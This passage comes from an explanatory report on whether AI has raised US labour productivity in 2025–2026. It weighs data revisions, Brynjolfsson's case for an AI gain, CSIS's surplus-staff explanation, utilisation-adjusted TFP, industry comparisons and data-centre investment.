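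An earlier revision instead lowered the estimate of productivity growth for the fourth quarter of 2025. Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4* reported a first estimate of 2.8%. FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026) reported that the estimate had fallen to 1.8% by March, because the bureau had cut its figure for output growth from 2.6% to 1.5%. The estimate for all of 2025 hardly changed, from 2.2% to 2.1%. Annual figures are therefore much better for detecting an AI effect of a few tenths of a percentage point, and a single quarter's figure is of little use.

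Measured hours may also be too low, which would make measured productivity too high. Fleming (2026) points out in *Q1 2026* that many businesses include unauthorised immigrants in the headcount they report to the monthly payroll survey but leave them out of their unemployment insurance records. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the insurance records to correct the survey, so it may remove people who are in fact working.

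In early 2026 the bureau lowered its estimate of job growth by about 403,000, or about 0.25% of American workers. Even if all 403,000 were really at work, this error would have raised measured productivity by only about 0.25%. That could matter when compared with a small AI effect, but it can't explain several years of faster growth.

### Brynjolfsson's case for an AI gain

Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, thinks AI has started to raise US productivity. In an early 2026 *Financial Times* article, described in The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, he noted that the economy had grown strongly at the end of 2025 even though employers had added far fewer workers than first estimated. He put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double its average over the previous decade. He believed companies had finished much of the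 early reorganisation around AI and were moving into a "harvest phase".

Brynjolfsson acknowledged that the data are noisy and that it takes several quarters to confirm a trend. He co-founded Workhelix, which helps businesses adopt AI, so he benefits if they expect it to pay off.

Later figures were less favourable. He cited fourth-quarter GDP growth of 3.7% for 2025, but in March the bureau estimated that business output grew by only 1.5% that quarter. The two measures cover different parts of the economy, but business accounts for about three-quarters of GDP. His 2.7% figure for productivity growth was also a little high. Productivity grew by 2.5% between the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025, and by 2.1% between the two years' averages.

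Productivity also didn't clearly speed up during 2026, though we might expect it to in a harvest phase. Fleming reports growth of 2.9% over the year to the first quarter and 2.1%, or perhaps 2.4%, over the year to the third. He does find that the underlying trend, which smooths out such swings, had risen to 2.5%, from below 2% between 2009 and 2019. But strong output with little hiring means productivity is growing, whatever the cause, so we can't conclude from it that AI is responsible.

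### Could firms be shedding surplus staff?

A firm that employs fewer idle people will also show faster productivity growth. Suppose a consultancy kept 100 staff in 2021 because it expected more business, but had only enough work for 90. If it later lets ten people go and produces the same amount, output per hour rises by 11%. That matches the rise in the earlier example, where AI replaced a tenth of the workers, but this time nobody has become better at the job. The gain happens only once.

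Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that this explains the recent pickup better than AI does. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares the period since 2022 with 2013–2019. Labour productivity growth rose from 1.3% to 2.4% a year, but output grew at almost the same pace as before. The change came from labour, whose annual growth was about 1.3 percentage points lower.

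During the computer boom, by contrast, output grew faster, by about 5% a year from 1995 to 2000 compared with its usual 3%. Hours worked were rising even between 1987 and 1995, when many offices already had computers but productivity was still growing only about 1.5% a year. CSIS finds the recent pattern closer to the recovery after the 2008 financial crisis, when firms produced more without hiring much.

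The comparison is useful, but slow growth in hours alone isn't evidence against an AI effect. If AI let firms produce the same amount with fewer people, as in Case B, output would also keep growing at its old pace while growth in hours slowed. CSIS objects that capital has grown more slowly too, which is hard to reconcile with heavy investment in new technology. But official measures of capital leave out most staff training and reorganisation, which could be a large part of firms' investment in AI.

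The pickup looks too large for Luck's explanation, surplus staff, to account for all of it. An extra 1.1 points of productivity growth a year from mid-2022 to the end of 2025 adds up to almost 4%, so firms across the economy would have had to start with about 4% more labour than they needed. That is a lot, given that job vacancies reached a record in early 2022. Surplus staff could still explain part of the pickup, especially in technology companies that hired heavily during the pandemic.

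In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office included an expected productivity gain from AI in its main forecast for the first time. Its rule of thumb is that lowering annual productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points adds about $300 billion to federal deficits over ten years. CSIS uses this rule to calculate that the government would borrow about $2.2 trillion more if all of the labour-driven pickup disappeared.

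### What does adjusting for utilisation do?

CSIS also cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of firms using their existing staff and equipment more intensively:

utilisation-adjusted TFP growth = TFP growth − growth in utilisation

Suppose a consultancy has 100 staff but only enough clients to keep 80 of them busy. When business recovers, all 100 are busy and output rises by 25%. Ordinary TFP rises too, because the consultancy produces more with the same number of people and computers. But its methods haven't improved, so the adjustment is meant to remove the 25%.

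Over the year to the first quarter of 2026, labour productivity grew by about 2.5%, while utilisation-adjusted TFP grew by only 0.07%. The TFP figure excludes gains from giving each worker more capital as well as gains from working people and machines harder, so the gap does not show that nearly all of the productivity growth came from working them harder.

In 2025, labour productivity grew by 2.1% and total factor productivity (TFP) by 0.8%, so about 1.3 points came from extra capital and changes in the mix of workers. If these contributed the same amount in the year to March 2026, labour productivity growth of 2.5% would correspond to TFP growth of about 1.2%. Adjusting for utilisation would then have removed only about 1.1 points, less than half of the difference between 2.5% and 0.07%.

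The adjustment is also uncertain, because nobody directly observes how hard people work. The San Francisco Fed infers effort largely from changes in hours per worker. This makes sense in a factory that adds overtime when orders rise, but employers report the same standard week for salaried office staff in busy and quiet months, so a single year of the adjusted figure is weak evidence about office work.

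The 0.07% figure is evidence against a large AI gain, but it is compatible with a small one. If AI had added 0.3 points, other influences would have had to subtract only about 0.2.

### Did the pickup begin before generative AI?

The timing suggests that AI didn't start the pickup in productivity. Syverson dates it to mid-2022, several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when investment in AI was still small relative to the economy. During the recovery from the pandemic, Americans also started more businesses and changed jobs more often, which can raise productivity by moving people to better employers.

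Carollo and other Federal Reserve staff reached a similar conclusion in research they mostly completed in June 2026. They think most of the pickup probably reflects causes older than the spread of generative AI, but they expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually.

AI could still have taken over from whatever started the pickup, and Syverson thinks this becomes more plausible the longer fast growth continues. But as of 2026, productivity has been growing about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than in the 2010s, and workers' reports of the time they save imply that AI added only about 0.3 points over the latest year. That estimate is probably high. On these figures, more than half of the pickup must have another cause.

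Many companies had also barely begun to use AI in important work. According to figures cited by Fleming, 19.8% of American firms used AI for any purpose in April 2026. In 2025, half of the technology firms in the S&P 500, a share index of very large companies, had integrated AI deeply into their operations, but fewer than 6% of the other firms in the index had.

### Have office industries pulled ahead?

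National averages could hide a large gain in the industries that use AI most. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) covers publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres, among other industries. Real output per worker in the sector rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy.

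Productivity in the information sector had already been growing by an average of 7.7% a year since 2010, so about 6 points of the latest growth are unusual. If the sector produces 5% of GDP, those 6 points would add about 0.3 points to national growth. That would be noticeable, but the sector employs only 1.8% of workers, so this isn't a gain across office work.

Some of the rise in output per worker may not come from using AI. Suppose a new data centre employs 50 people and adds $100 million of value a year, or $2 million per employee. When it opens, output per worker in the information sector rises even if no journalist or programmer works any faster. The St. Louis Fed compares output with the number of workers and does not adjust for the extra machines.

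TFP figures, which adjust for equipment and purchased services, are much less striking. The table gives 2024 results from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025). The middle columns show how many percentage points of labour productivity growth came from extra capital and purchased inputs per hour.

| | Labour productivity | Extra capital | Extra purchased inputs | TFP in 2024 | Average TFP growth, 2019–24 |
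|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 5.3% | 3.1 | 1.4 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Finance and insurance | 2.2% | 0.9 | 2.0 | −0.8% | −0.4% |
| Professional and technical services | 3.1% | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.2% | 2.5% |

Labour productivity rose in all three industries. In information and finance, the rise came mostly from more equipment or purchased inputs per hour of work. Total factor productivity (TFP) grew more slowly than its recent average in all three. These were early estimates, which the bureau revised in March 2026 to include new employment data, according to its *Revised Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2026).

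The 2025 figures show no broad improvement. Targeted News Service reported in November 2026 that total factor productivity had risen in only 7 of 19 major industries, led by wholesale trade. Labour productivity rose that year by 4.4% in wholesale trade and 2.9% in retail, so some of the best recent results came from outside the main office industries. Wholesalers also employ many office staff, but their gains could equally have come from their warehouses.

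The price index errors discussed earlier make these comparisons harder because they can make professional services look less productive than they are. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) also stopped publishing productivity figures for accounting and bookkeeping in August after a change in its source data.

The best case for a shift in office work comes from a much broader group of industries. In *A Productivity Regime Shift in the White-Collar Core*, Levanon combined finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services, which he puts at more than 40% of GDP. For decades these industries hired more people as they grew, except around recessions. Since 2022 their output has kept rising while employment has stopped growing or fallen. Growth in output per employee has sped up in these industries but stayed fairly stable in other private industries.

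This fits the shortfall in white-collar jobs described earlier, and it appears in the industries where we would look for an effect of AI. But Levanon does not attribute the change to AI on this evidence. He counts employees instead of hours, and his output and employment figures come from agencies that define the industries slightly differently. Overhiring during the pandemic and a smaller share of junior staff could also explain the rise in output per employee.

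### Did heavier users of AI grow faster?

A better test compares industries by how much they use AI. Highfill and Samuels at the Bureau of Economic Analysis did this for 2022 and 2023. Their method, which they also used in their study of prices, allows for earlier differences between industries. According to a summary by New Space Economy, TFP grew about 2 percentage points a year faster in industries that use AI heavily. Labour productivity grew about 1 point a year faster, though this result is less statistically certain.

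An effect of 2 points is too large to come mainly from generative AI. In a Census Bureau survey from late 2023, only 3.9% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services. If firms that used AI accounted for 15% of output in the heavy-using industries, they would have had to become about 13% more productive every year (2 ÷ 0.15) to raise the average by 2 points. Some other advantage of these industries probably explains much of the result. When Highfill and Samuels identified heavy users from 2018 data instead, the productivity gain was weaker.

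Syverson used more recent data in an article for the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank. For each sector he calculated:

contribution to national productivity growth = sector's productivity growth × its share of all hours worked

He then compared each sector's contribution in 2019–2025 with its contribution in 2007–2019, and checked whether contributions had risen more in sectors where more firms used AI in 2025. On average they had, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

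Retail weakened this correlation, because its productivity growth sped up a great deal even though few retailers used AI. Without retail, the correlation was more than twice as strong and less likely to be due to chance. Syverson warns against relying on this, since there are few sectors and removing the one that fits a pattern worst can make the pattern look stronger. Another weakness is that about half of the later period came before ChatGPT. That period also includes the pandemic, which helped some sectors and hurt others for reasons unrelated to AI.

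CSIS tried six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries' productivity had sped up by 2024, or where labour growth had slowed most after 2022. But labour growth slowed most in the industries that had kept more workers than they needed through 2021, even after CSIS accounted for AI exposure.

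This is the strongest evidence for the surplus-staff explanation, because it tests both explanations on the same industries. But the detailed data end in 2024, before much of the growth in AI use, and an industry can be exposed to AI without using it much. Luck accepts that individual firms may have gained and says only that the results rule out effects big enough to move whole industries by 2024.

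These three tests give different answers partly because they cover different years and define AI use differently. They also need to allow for a long-standing difference between industries. David, de Souza and Schommer (2025), in *Concentrated Growth*, found that information technology had contributed disproportionately to American TFP growth for about four decades. Technology firms are now among the heaviest users of AI, so this older pattern can easily be mistaken for an effect of AI.

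### Could the growth come from building data centres?

AI can raise GDP before it makes office workers more productive, because building data centres counts as investment. Carpinelli and colleagues report that American investment in computers and related equipment grew at annual rates of 104%, 62% and 46% in the first three quarters of 2025. In the first quarter, information technology added 7.6 percentage points to the growth of private investment. Total private investment grew by only 7.1%, so all other investment combined must have fallen.

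Much of this spending adds nothing to American GDP because it buys imported equipment. American companies design most AI chips, but factories in Asia make most of them, and firms in several countries assemble the servers. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $65 million on imported servers. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $65 million, so GDP rises by only $35 million.

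The Decoder's article suggests that spending on AI infrastructure could account for much of the growth that Brynjolfsson attributes to productivity. This is less likely once we subtract imports, because Carpinelli and colleagues find that so much of the hardware comes from abroad that the investment boom added less to GDP growth than the headline figures suggest. Construction also takes many hours of work, so it can raise output without raising productivity much.

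A data centre's effect on productivity can grow once it opens, because it produces a lot with few staff. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that selling services from the new centres could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment in them had so far. This would be a gain for the companies that produce AI, and we could learn little from it about whether law firms and banks were using AI productively.

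### What would we expect to see?

The explanations differ in what they predict for output, hours and prices, as the table shows.

| Explanation | Output | Hours | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has made its users more productive | Grows faster, or keeps its old pace if firms use the gain to employ fewer people | Grow slowly or fall where firms use AI heavily | Rise more slowly for work that AI makes cheaper |
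| Firms are shedding surplus staff | Keeps its old pace | Slow where firms had kept too many people, then recover | No lasting change |
| Productivity improved for reasons older than generative AI | Grows faster, including in industries with little AI | No particular link to AI use | Rise more slowly wherever costs fell |
| Companies are building data centres | Investment grows fast, but imports offset much of it | Rise in construction | Rise for chips and other scarce inputs |

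Business output grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024, which doesn't favour a large gain from AI. Hours worked fell slightly around the end of 2025, at annual rates of 0.2% and then 0.7%, before rising by 0.3% in the second quarter of 2026. This pattern is about as consistent with AI as with firms cutting surplus staff. The strong results in retail and wholesale trade are consistent with an improvement that has little to do with generative AI.

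Prices are the hardest to interpret. Labour costs per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7% in the third quarter, revised to 2.0% in December, but they fall whenever productivity grows faster than pay, whatever the cause. Prices rose more slowly in AI-using industries in 2022 and 2023, as we would expect if AI cut costs, but legal prices rose by 6.3% in the year to October 2026. Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centres has raised the prices of memory chips and some other goods enough to increase overall inflation, so AI may be raising some prices while lowering others.

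Hiring data could help show whether productivity growth has risen because of AI or because firms have shed surplus staff. A firm can shed its surplus only once, so if that is the main cause, productivity growth should fall back towards 1.5% when hiring returns to normal. If productivity keeps growing by more than 2% while firms take on more people, surplus staff can't be the reason. Detailed industry data for 2025 and 2026 could show whether productivity is growing fastest in industries that use AI heavily, although in law and consulting the answer will depend on whether the price indexes are accurate.
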